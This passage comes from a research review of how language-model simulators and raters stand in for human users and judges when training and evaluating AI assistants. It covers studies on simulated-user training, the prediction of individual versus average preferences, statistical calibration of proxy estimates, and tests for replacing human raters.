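On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the simplest user by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but the two didn't differ significantly in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that a good story or edit depends more on what the user wants, while a maths answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem, which talking to simulated users does little to improve. The more detailed results are consistent with this explanation, since training with the fine-tuned user made answers clearer and more specific but didn't significantly improve numerical accuracy or code.

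They also suggest that unrealistic simulated users do the most damage on open-ended tasks because the conversation drifts further from real behaviour with each turn. WildBench can't test this directly, since it supplies the earlier turns and the assistant writes only one reply. The gaps on WildBench must therefore come from how training changed individual replies.

The human study covered only writing, so its 58% probably overstates the benefit for people who want help with code. The results are also limited to English and to assistants with at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Model raters supplied both the training rewards and the WildBench results, although the benchmark used a separate set of raters. Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter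 assistant gave the same ordering on WildBench, which makes the ordering somewhat more credible.

Much of the gain may not require simulated users. The researchers also trained an assistant without them, by having it write single replies to real, recorded conversations. It met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, almost as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user and more than any trained with a role-played user. It had an advantage on WildBench because the benchmark uses the same task as its training. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained on recorded conversations. No one compared these two assistants in conversations with people.

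### A smaller gap in a later study

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. On WildBench, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-played user and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned user. Training with the role-played user therefore produced a gain of 11.0 points, compared with 11.8 for the fine-tuned user. In the earlier study, which used the same assistant and a role-played user that also started from real first messages, the gains were only 4.3 and 9.4 points, respectively.

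The studies used different simulators and raters, and the later one rewarded each reply rather than the whole conversation, so it's hard to say why the gap shrank. Naous and colleagues report three runs per assistant that repeat only the test, so differences of less than a point mean little. They didn't test the assistants with people.

Their main contribution is a fine-tuned user simulator that writes a private assessment of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before answering. Using this rating as the reward removes the need for a separate rater and cuts the computation by more than half. An assistant trained this way met 41.4% of the requirements, about the same as one trained with a separate rater. On SimulatorArena's conversations, the simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with real users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size role-playing the user.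 But the simulator learned from assessments that another language model wrote by guessing what WildChat's users were thinking. In *MIMESIS*, Wu et al. (2026) trained a simulator partly on people's own accounts of why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies.

### A role-played user with a narrow job

A prompted simulator did improve results with people in a study by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. The simulated user had a detailed description of the wanted image, while the assistant received a request with $k$ of the details removed. The reward was the share it recovered:

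$$u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y)$$

where $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the assistant's final description $y$ contains missing detail $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. In simulated conversations, training raised the share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When neither assistant could ask questions, training made almost no difference, so the gain came from better questions.

The researchers then had 76 people describe a picture to the trained and untrained assistants over 456 rounds, answering as many questions as they liked. The generated image moved closer to the target during conversations with both assistants, but it improved nearly twice as much with the trained one. With the trained assistant, people also answered fewer questions (2.8 on average, compared with 4.9) and finished sooner, though their answers were longer. Across several measures of similarity, the trained assistant's advantage was only 0.01 to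 0.03 with people, much smaller than the 0.04 to 0.20 with simulated users.

Role-playing may have been good enough because the simulated user only had to answer questions about a description. A good question reveals the same detail however politely the user answers. The rater also checked for specific facts instead of judging overall helpfulness, which left less room for its own biases. An assistant trained with users who lost patience at random did no better with impatient simulated users than one trained with patient users.

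*UserRL* (2025) had five computer science students test assistants that had been trained with simulated users. The students' task was limited to judging a model's questions and guesses against a hidden answer. The models tended to do better with the students than with simulated users, mainly because the students gave hints.

Pranav M R and colleagues didn't ask participants which assistant they preferred. Participants could also look at the target picture throughout, so the study doesn't show how well the trained assistant would help someone who hasn't decided what they want.

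## Average preferences and individual preferences

People preferred the best assistant in Suh and colleagues' study to the untrained one 58% of the time, so they preferred the untrained one in about two choices out of five. A developer who releases the best assistant gives it to everyone, including the people who liked the untrained one better. A preference proxy that gives one answer for everybody has the same limitation. Its answer may fit the typical person, or a group such as beginners, but not the particular person about to work with the AI system.

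Raw agreement can hide this. In the earlier example where 70% of people prefer partner A, a proxy that always outputs A agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two people agree only 58% of the time. If the share who prefer A is $p$, and $p$ is at least half, the proxy's lead is

$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

A proxy that always predicts the majority choice can predict someone's choice better than another person's choice would, even though it uses no information about that individual. Its lead peaks at 12.5 percentage points when three-quarters of people prefer one of two options, and is zero when people are evenly split or unanimous. If the split is 70/30 and preferences are stable, the proxy will be wrong about the same 30% of people every time.

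Knowing which group a person belongs to helps a proxy predict their preference only if it changes the best guess. Suppose 60% of users are beginners and the rest are experts, and 90% of beginners but only 40% of experts prefer A to B. Overall, 70% prefer A, so a proxy that always guesses A is right 70% of the time. A proxy that guesses A for beginners and B for experts is right 78% of the time. If instead half of users are beginners, and 85% of beginners and 55% of experts prefer A, the overall figure is still 70%, but knowing the group adds nothing because A is the best guess for both.

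### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The study used 28 short life stories, each covering someone's work, family, hobbies and death. The stories varied in their subject's income, age at death and year of death, and in whether they mentioned hardship at work or good health. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" GPT-5.4 was given the same pairs and told it was an adult American. The survey's results were still unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

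| Compared with a person's choice | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

(The percentages follow from the correlations. When both options are about equally popular overall, the correlation is the share of cases that agree minus the share that disagree.)

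Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer at random 30% of the time, and that in an average pair 20% of people truly prefer the less popular life. If so, a proxy that always picked the more popular life would match about 71% of choices. One that always picked the life each person truly preferred would match 85%, which is all of the non-random answers and half of the random ones. GPT-5.4 matched 68%, just short of the 71%. It could not approach 85% because its prompt contained nothing about the respondent. The researchers write that they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals.

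GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be 100% or well below the estimates.

Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but not at predicting how much they value things. Choices can be used to calculate how much income people would trade for a longer life. The figure calculated from GPT-5.4's predictions was 44% higher than the figure from people's own choices when the model answered directly, and 126% higher when it reasoned first.

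All these choices concern whole lives, and nobody in the study worked with an AI system. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models learn what people value from novels, obituaries and online discussions. Much less of that writing is about what makes a good partner in a shared kitchen, so the result may not apply to joint tasks.

### Choosing between two designs

Even the majority's preference can be hard to predict. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used 29 preference tests that organisations had run on the research platform UXtweak. Participants compared versions of, for example, an app screen or a notification, picked one and often explained why. The tests included 78 such tasks and 2,073 participants. The models received the same images and questions.

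In the standard setup, the prompt described the audience as a whole, and GPT-4.1 wrote answers for simulated participants in batches of 20. The researchers then changed one part of this setup at a time.

| Setup | Tasks in which the split of choices differed significantly from people's |
|---|---|
| Standard | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model | 38% |
| Lower temperature | 41% |
| Lower top-p, which limits the model to its likeliest next words | 38% |
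| No details about the audience | 46% |
| One simulated person at a time | 91% |

The most popular design among GPT-4.1's simulated participants was also people's favourite in 53% of tasks, compared with 65% for GPT-5.2. Kuric and colleagues conclude that models fail to predict design preferences and that using a newer model doesn't help. Their claim about newer models is too strong, because a 12-point gap over 78 tasks could be due to chance, but the data can't rule out a real improvement. Their claim that models fail is hard to assess without knowing how often guessing would find the favourite, or how often a second group of people would choose the same one. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform serves research with real participants. Still, a design team that relied on GPT-5.2 would have picked the wrong favourite in about a third of these tasks.

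The last row of the table shows the results when each simulated participant had an individual persona. On a scale from 0, where everyone picks the same design, to 1, an even split, real people averaged 0.86 and the individual personas only 0.28. This may be because, as in the 70% example, a model that can't tell people apart does best by predicting the option it expects to be popular for each person, which gives nearly everyone the same choice. Describing the whole audience at once produced an average of 0.93, which made people look more evenly split than they were.

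The models' justifications differed from people's even when the choices matched. People often compared specific differences between the designs, such as having an element on the left or the right, or described how a design made them feel. The models' answers tended to contain praise for general qualities such as clarity, or to focus on a button that was identical in every version. Some of these answers joined praise and criticism with no logical link, as in "Visibility is great, but makes me hesitant to recommend". The simulated participants' answers never included open dislike of all the options, complaints about unfamiliar wording or objections to sharing personal information, which are among the most useful things a design team can learn from such a test.

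### Information that could make a proxy individual

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much a proxy knows about individuals by first removing what everyone has in common. They divide each survey answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average for the question} + \text{person's general tendency} + \text{person's specific response} + \text{noise}$$

The general tendency is a person's habit of giving high or low answers to most questions. The specific response is closest to what people usually call an individual preference, such as liking jazz more than most people do. To separate it from noise, the researchers used a dataset in which about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice. Of the variation around the average answers, 55% was specific response, 6% was general tendency and 39% was noise. A person's own earlier answer to a question recovered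 58% of the specific response, while a language model with a detailed record of the person, but without that answer, recovered about 10%.

On the usual accuracy scores, predicting the average human answer for everyone beat the language model in all four datasets, by one to three points out of 100. (The average can't replace a proxy, since someone has to ask other people the question first.) This finding casts doubt on some impressive results, such as the interview-based simulations, reported by Hullman and colleagues, that reached 85% of people's own consistency. Ahn and colleagues didn't reanalyse that study, but in their similar dataset the language model reached 89% on this measure and the average answer reached 93%. High accuracy of this kind therefore doesn't show that a simulation captures how a particular person differs from the average.

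Demographic information does little to help models predict individual preferences. In another of the four datasets, a prompt with demographic information explained 2.2% of the variation between individuals, and one with the person's full record explained 4.4%. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four language models on two large surveys, and none predicted individuals' answers better than a simple lookup based on demographics. On the survey about values in different countries, the models did at least 14 percentage points worse than the lookup. When Abdel Haq and colleagues added each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, GPT-5.4 changed many of its choices, but they came no closer to the respondent's.

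People with the same demographics can be very different. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom eats 800 calories in a day and the other 2,200. A model given only their demographics cannot distinguish them.

*A profile* can describe someone's personality or attitudes. When Abdel Haq and colleagues added eight attitudes towards matters such as risk, money and long life, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. In SimulatorArena, profiles taken from real conversations helped somewhat more, but predictions for single conversations remained weak.

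Personality may affect which model people prefer in collaborative tasks. In *Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 32 students worked with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on data analysis, poems, an email and a historical puzzle. The average helpfulness ratings were almost equal, at 3.87 and 3.85 out of 5. But students whom a questionnaire classed as "Rationals" rated GPT-4 at 4.3 and Claude at 3.7, while "Idealists" rated GPT-4 at 3.6 and Claude at 4.4. A proxy could predict the overall averages perfectly and still miss that the two groups preferred different models.

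This evidence is weak, however. For each of the four personality types, only four students tried each model, and none tried both. If each student counts once, chance alone would produce a difference as large as either of these about 10% of the time, according to a standard test. Both models are also long out of date.

An interview can cover what a questionnaire leaves out. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports that simulations based on two-hour interviews predict people's other survey answers better than simulations based on demographics. But it argues that interviews bring out people's traits rather than the rules they use to make decisions. It also cites an experiment in which adaptive interviews predicted marketing ratings no better than a fixed questionnaire did. These studies used surveys, so it's unclear how well a short interview would predict which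 AI partner someone prefers.

*Past choices* are the most promising source because they can contain the specific response, but the earlier questions have to be closely related to the new one. Ahn and colleagues' model recovered roughly a quarter of the specific response on questions about people's support for policies, but only about 1% on most other topics. In joint work, the same questions recur, such as how long a reply should be or who fetches the plates, so earlier answers may be more useful there than in a survey of new topics.

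Fine-tuning a model on human answers doesn't guarantee that it can stand in for an individual either. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, fine-tuning raised the spread of the model's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the model recovered less than half as much of what was specific to each person's response as it had before.

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant can learn a user's preferences from past sessions of joint problem-solving. The assistant wrote notes on the user's preferences after each session and read them before the next. Each simulated user had three preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end. With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, the notes reduced the number of times users had to enforce their preferences from 3.0 to 2.0 per session and raised the share of problems solved from 42% to 46%.

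Nineteen people then worked through three sessions with and without the notes. By the third coding session, the median conversation took six turns with notes and ten without. But the participants were using preferences supplied by the study, and they made sure the assistant followed them. The study therefore shows that an assistant can remember preferences users state openly, but not that it can work them out from behaviour. Participants also found the notes less effective than restating a preference, and less helpful when the sessions mixed coding, writing and maths.

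### Preferences that form or change during the work

People sometimes have no preference yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Nobody stated a preference for all ten straight away. People gave a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study counted any non-blank answer as a preference, so some of these preferences may not have lasted. Offering help with every feature may also have encouraged people to ask for it.

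Saracay and colleagues built a simulated user on this basis. At turn $t$ it has preferences about a set of features $S_t$, and the assistant's message can add to that set:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{\text{features that the message helped the user understand}\}$$

The simulated user can form preferences about some features from a question alone, but needs an example or an explanation for others. At the end, it picks a product using only the preferences it has formed so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but Claude and this simulated user together found it only 28% of the time after five turns. An ordinary simulated user, whose preferences are complete from the start, would hide this weakness and reward an assistant for asking long lists of questions that many people can't answer.

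Other simulators also reveal preferences gradually. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), the user starts with a few vague aims and discovers more specific ones when the assistant asks about them or offers something that fits. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) argues that gradual discovery makes its simulated user specify tasks much as people do. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) starts from a final request with a known answer and works backwards to construct the earlier ones, because labelling what real users want at every turn would cost too much.

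The researchers decided in advance what the sweater shopper and the user with a known final request would end up wanting. This makes success easy to score, but it leaves out people who would have wanted something else if the assistant had shown them different examples. For these people, the assistant helps create the preference it then satisfies, and a proxy consulted beforehand has no settled preference to predict. Saracay and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated user never revises a preference, whereas real people may.

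People's preferences can also change as the task changes. In Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, the agent that went after low-value targets was popular when targets were scarce but much less popular when they were plentiful. A proxy therefore needs information about the current state of the task as well as about the person, and a profile written before the task began doesn't include that state.

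### When an average is enough

A default setting has to be the same for everyone, so a designer couldn't tailor it to each person even with perfect predictions of individual preferences. Ahn and colleagues also point out that a study estimating a population average doesn't need to reconstruct every person. Across 133 questions in one of their datasets, the model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.77 and were off by an average of 8.6 points out of 100. That is probably accurate enough to discard a clearly unpopular option but not to choose between two close ones.

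Language models are also suitable for early design. Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using them as inexpensive pilots to show which features are worth including in a survey of people. A mistake at that stage does little harm if the survey follows, though a good option that the model rejects may never be included in the survey. The risk is higher for visual designs, where the models often misidentified the favourite.

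The most popular option isn't always the best default, because some people may care more than others. Suppose 70% of users rate partner A one point higher than B, while the other 30% rate A four points lower. On average, A scores half a point lower than B ($0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$), even though most people prefer it. A proxy for choosing defaults should therefore predict how strongly people feel as well as which option they would pick. Letting people change the default reduces harm to the minority. Most of McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked players chose the partner whose settings they could adjust.

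## Checking and correcting a proxy with human data

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer partner A to partner B, has a proxy's answers for 2,000 cases and can afford to ask 200 people. The developer could use the human answers to improve the proxy until it seems interchangeable with people, and then rely on it. Or the developer could leave the proxy as it is, use the human answers to measure its average error, and subtract that error from the proxy's estimate of the share. Hullman and colleagues call the first method the heuristic approach and the second statistical calibration.

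### Improving the proxy until it passes for a person

Researchers who take the heuristic approach compare a model with people on some cases, then use the model alone on similar ones. If the match is poor, they rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model. They have accepted many kinds of match as good enough, including effects in the same direction, high correlations and answers that readers can't tell from human ones.

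Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, achieved that last kind of match with simulated users of a conversational search system. They used a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones and measured its success by the AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. No prompt they tried brought the AUC below 0.85. Prompting for realism also failed in the τ-bench study with 451 people. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC to 0.45, and human readers couldn't tell the simulated dialogues from real ones either. On turns where real users found nothing relevant, a prompted simulator got a relevant passage 57% of the time, which made the search system look better than it was.

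Hullman and colleagues give two conditions for using a model's answers without correction. One is that the model's training data must not include the scenarios under study or others from the same population. Otherwise, the model's accuracy on the tested cases may overstate its accuracy on the rest. This condition is hard to verify because developers of the largest proprietary models typically don't release their training data.

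The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the researcher's estimate. Even small errors can do this. For example, if a proxy rates agent A four points too high and agent B four points too low, its average error is zero, but it overstates A's lead by eight points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a regression using a model's labels, which were 90% accurate, was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Showing that the errors on new cases are harmless would require knowing people's answers to those cases, which would make the model unnecessary.

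They therefore consider the heuristic approach suitable for exploratory work, such as deciding which designs to test with people. For confirmatory research, which tests a specific claim about people, they recommend calibration. Calibration also rests on assumptions, but researchers can state them and often arrange for them to hold. In one set of simulated experiments they describe, a model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Such errors could mislead a developer even in exploratory work, because the difference between two similar agents is likely to be small.

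### Subtracting the proxy's error

The simplest correction follows from an identity. If $h$ is a person's answer to a case and $p$ is the proxy's, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathbb{E}[p] + \mathbb{E}[h - p]$$

This is true however bad the proxy is. The developer can estimate the first term on the right from many cases that only the proxy has answered, and the second from a validation sample. With $N$ proxy-only cases and $n$ validation cases, the corrected estimate is

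$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - p_i)$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the general method, which also works for quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. It gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions.

Because the two sets of cases are separate, their variances add:

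$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{h-p}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the proxy's answers and $\sigma_{h-p}^2$ is the variance of its errors. An estimate from the $n$ people alone would have a variance of $\sigma_h^2/n$, so the correction helps only if the proxy's errors vary clearly less than people's answers do. A proxy that is right on average may be useless if its errors are erratic, whereas one that rates every session two points too high is ideal because its errors don't vary.

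Suppose the developer's proxy prefers partner A in 70% of the 2,000 cases. In the 200 validation cases, the proxy prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer A 55% of the time. The proxy's figure is 13 points too high, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

The precision depends on how often the person and the proxy disagree about the same case. Count a preference for A as 1 and for B as 0. The difference $h - p$ is then 1, 0 or −1, and if the two disagree in a share $d$ of cases, its variance is $d - 0.13^2$. With $d = 0.25$, the standard error is

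$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{2000} + \frac{0.25 - 0.13^2}{200}} \approx 0.036$$

The 200 people alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/200} \approx 0.035$, so the 2,000 proxy answers have added nothing. If the proxy and the people disagree in only 15% of cases, the standard error falls to about 0.028, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 62%. The interval from people alone runs from 48% to 62%, which includes an even split. Even an unlimited number of proxy answers would only reduce the standard error from 0.028 to 0.026, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the validation sample.

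*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the proxy a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{h} - \lambda\,(\bar{p}_n - \bar{p}_N)$$

where $\bar{h}$ is people's average and $\bar{p}_n$ and $\bar{p}_N$ are the proxy's averages in the validation sample and in the other cases. A weight of 0 ignores the proxy, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. The weight that minimises the variance is

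$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, p)}{\sigma_p^2\,(1 + n/N)}$$

In the example, this is about 0.5 when disagreement is 25% and 0.7 when it is 15%. With a tuned weight, the result is essentially never less precise than the human data alone.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | People needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone, uncorrected | 70% | 0.010 | n/a (biased) |
| 200 people alone | 55% | 0.035 | 200 |
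| Simple correction, 25% disagreement | 57% | 0.036 | 195 |
| Tuned correction, 25% disagreement | 56% | 0.031 | 259 |
| Simple correction, 15% disagreement | 57% | 0.028 | 321 |
| Tuned correction, 15% disagreement | 56% | 0.026 | 375 |

The uncorrected proxy has by far the smallest standard error but the least accurate estimate. A developer who reported only its confidence interval, 68% to 72%, would present a wrong estimate with too much confidence.

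### How much the correction gains in practice

The 15% disagreement rate in the example is optimistic. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' study of life stories, GPT-5.4 disagreed with people about 32% of the time. At that rate, the simple correction in the example would have a standard error of 0.040, which is larger than the standard error from using the human data alone.

With a tuned weight, the gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy's answers and people's. The human sample is in effect multiplied by

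$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2/(1 + n/N)}$$

In SimulatorArena, simulated students' ratings of single conversations had a correlation of 0.36 with real students' ratings. At that correlation, adding ten simulated conversations for each real one gives about the same precision as a 13% larger human sample. Published results are similar. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* found gains of up to 14% on two large surveys.

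In a blog post about the paper *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman suggests that researchers shouldn't expect the large gains that models bring when they label text. People's answers in experiments and surveys are often noisier than such labels, and a model can't predict noise. The paper also raises the question of whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the error still needs the model. The researcher probably doesn't need it for a one-minute survey question, but if a joint task takes each person 20 minutes, using the model may be worthwhile even if it reduces the number of participants needed by only a tenth.

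### What breaks the correction

The formula assumes that the validation cases are a random sample of the same population as the other cases. Suppose half of the users are beginners, and the proxy overstates the preference for A by 6 points among beginners and 20 points among experienced users. Its average error is 13 points, as before. If only experienced users take part in the validation, the developer will subtract 20 points and report 50% instead of 57%. Weighting the groups by their real shares solves the problem if the sample includes some of each group, but not if a group is missing. Real simulators can be much less accurate for some groups than others, as Seshadri and colleagues found for speakers of different dialects. Optional surveys are also a common source of unrepresentative samples, since the people who answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

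The validation cases also have to be ones that weren't used to build or choose the proxy. If the developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that best matches the 200 people, some of the match is luck, and the error measured on those same people will be too small.

A correction for one set of agents may not suit another. In SimulatorArena's tutoring data, both people and simulated students rated six assistants. If a developer had human ratings for only five of them, they could use the average error on those five to correct the simulated rating of the sixth. Repeating this for each assistant in turn would bring five of the six ratings closer to people's. But Llama 3.1 8B, which the simulation had rated 0.22 points too low, would end up roughly 0.95 points too low, because the simulation had rated all the others too high. The developer could not have detected this from the simulated data alone.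 A model that predicts the error from features of the agent or task might do better, but it would still be extrapolating.

### Conversations that aren't the same case

The correction needs a person's answer and the proxy's answer to the same case. This is simple for a question about a robot's plan or a finished transcript, because the person and the proxy can read the same text. It is much harder when the proxy plays the user. The simulated user's second message differs from the real user's, so the assistant's reply differs too, and within a few turns the two users are having different conversations.

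*PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated conversations with the same models in the same subject areas. The simulated users drifted towards different topics and were more sycophantic, averaging 3.41 out of 10, compared with 1.18 for people. Replaying a real user's messages to a new assistant doesn't solve the problem. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that a recorded session doesn't show what the user should say to an assistant that behaves differently. For example, "That's the wrong reservation" makes sense only if the assistant has looked up the wrong reservation.

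So a developer can't safely correct a model rater's scores for simulated conversations by subtracting the error measured on real ones. Simulated conversations contain extra thank-yous, which may make the rater more generous.

One solution is to use the rater only on real conversations. The developer asks a random sample of users for ratings, and the model rates everyone's conversations. Another is to define a case by what is fixed before the conversation starts, such as the goal, the assistant and the type of user. The proxy is then the simulator and the rater together, and the developer compares the rating at the end of a real conversation with the rating at the end of a simulated one. This makes the correction valid again, but the two conversations can differ by chance, which makes the errors more variable and the gain smaller.

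Individual turns are rarely independent cases either. Suppose 20 people each rate ten replies, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 ratings then estimate the average only as precisely as about 54 independent ratings would ($200/(1 + 9 \times 0.3)$).

### Tests for replacing human raters

Developers sometimes want a yes-or-no answer about whether a model can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people to rate 50 to 100 items:

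1. Leave out one person. For each item, compare how well that person's rating and the model's rating match those of the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
3. The model beats this person if $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$.
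4. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. The test is therefore most lenient where the human ratings are probably best. With experts, a model can pass with $\rho^f = 0.75$ and $\rho^h = 0.90$, given enough items. Using such a model may be sensible given the savings, but passing the test doesn't mean that it is as good as the experts.

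None of the six models Calderon and colleagues tested passed on a set of choices between two chatbot conversations when given only the instructions. Newer models have since replaced all six. Whether a model passed also depended on the exact question. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed for features involving colour but struggled with shape. The researchers recommend testing each subject area separately, and the same reasoning supports testing each rating question in a joint task separately.

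Their test requires the same people to rate many of the same items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement, so each item can have different raters as long as it has at least three. Their program repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the model's and measures agreement before and after. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ the agreement with the model included, the model passes if

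$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

in at least 95% of the draws. When people's agreement is 0.40, for example, adding the model may reduce it to no less than 0.34. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95, but it also gave each model several chances to pass by luck. One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 that were less accurate than people did.

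They recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a model that answers at random can pass. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets about preferences between AI outputs, including 0.12 for choices between generated images. Passing the test on such data means little, since it only shows that people's answers are about as hard to predict from one another as from the model.

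Both tests also reward the majority view. When items have fixed categories, the ideal rater in Calderon and colleagues' test always gives the majority's answer. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed. They offer a variant that tests each group separately, and a stricter one that fails a model if it makes people's ratings look more uniform than they are.

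Neither test applies directly to people's ratings of their own sessions, because each session has only one such rating, from the person who took part. The tests can justify using a model in place of an outside observer, but not in place of the user.

### Designing a validation study for a joint task

Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for cases with only one trusted expert, which tests whether the model matches the expert better than less expert people do. A developer could adapt it to fill this gap by treating each participant in a joint task as the expert on their own preference. Participants would work with two agents, rate both and choose one for another round. Observers and the model would then rate recordings of the same sessions. If the observers predict participants' ratings clearly better than the model does, the fault lies in the model. If the model predicts them as well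 as the observers do, any remaining error probably comes from not having taken part in the task.

The tasks need to be chosen as carefully as the participants. Hullman and colleagues describe one approach, which is to list every scenario of interest by varying the task's settings, draw a random sample, and use one part of it to choose the prompt and the other to measure accuracy. For Overcooked, the list might combine every kitchen with every agent and time limit. The measured accuracy is then valid for the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but not for other kitchens. A developer who plans to use the proxy on future agents should also hold out some agents entirely, because new rounds with familiar agents don't test for the kind of error seen with Llama 3.1 8B.

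Agreement among people is a useful ceiling for a proxy's agreement with them. A proxy that only rates recordings should be compared with several observers of the same recording, whose ratings show how well people agree about one session. A proxy that simulates the whole session should be compared with several participants who do the same task with the same agent, because their experiences also differ, partly through luck. Having some participants repeat their choice later would show how much of the disagreement is inconsistency.

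The study should also test whether the proxy ranks agents as people do. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did this with six simulators and nine agents, based on 351 real sessions in which people had built things like apps and games. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of agents ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The best simulator, taken from SimulatorArena, scored 0.67, reversing six of the 36 pairs. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44 and reversed ten, although it behaved more like the real users. With only nine agents, a difference of four pairs could be due to chance. The human ranking was also indirect, because a model inferred satisfaction from real users' messages. The same model labelled the simulated users' messages, so the two rankings may share some of its errors.

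One of their examples shows how a simulator can miss a difference between agents. A user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

A developer can test whether a validation study would catch such failures by deliberately sabotaging the proxy. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues altered a simulator in ten ways, such as instructing it to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the changes, and all three missed the favouritism. The researchers' own set detected all ten, though they developed it after identifying these gaps. It detected sabotage much better across many sessions than in single ones, where its best measure separated sabotaged from ordinary simulations with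 an AUC of only 0.62.

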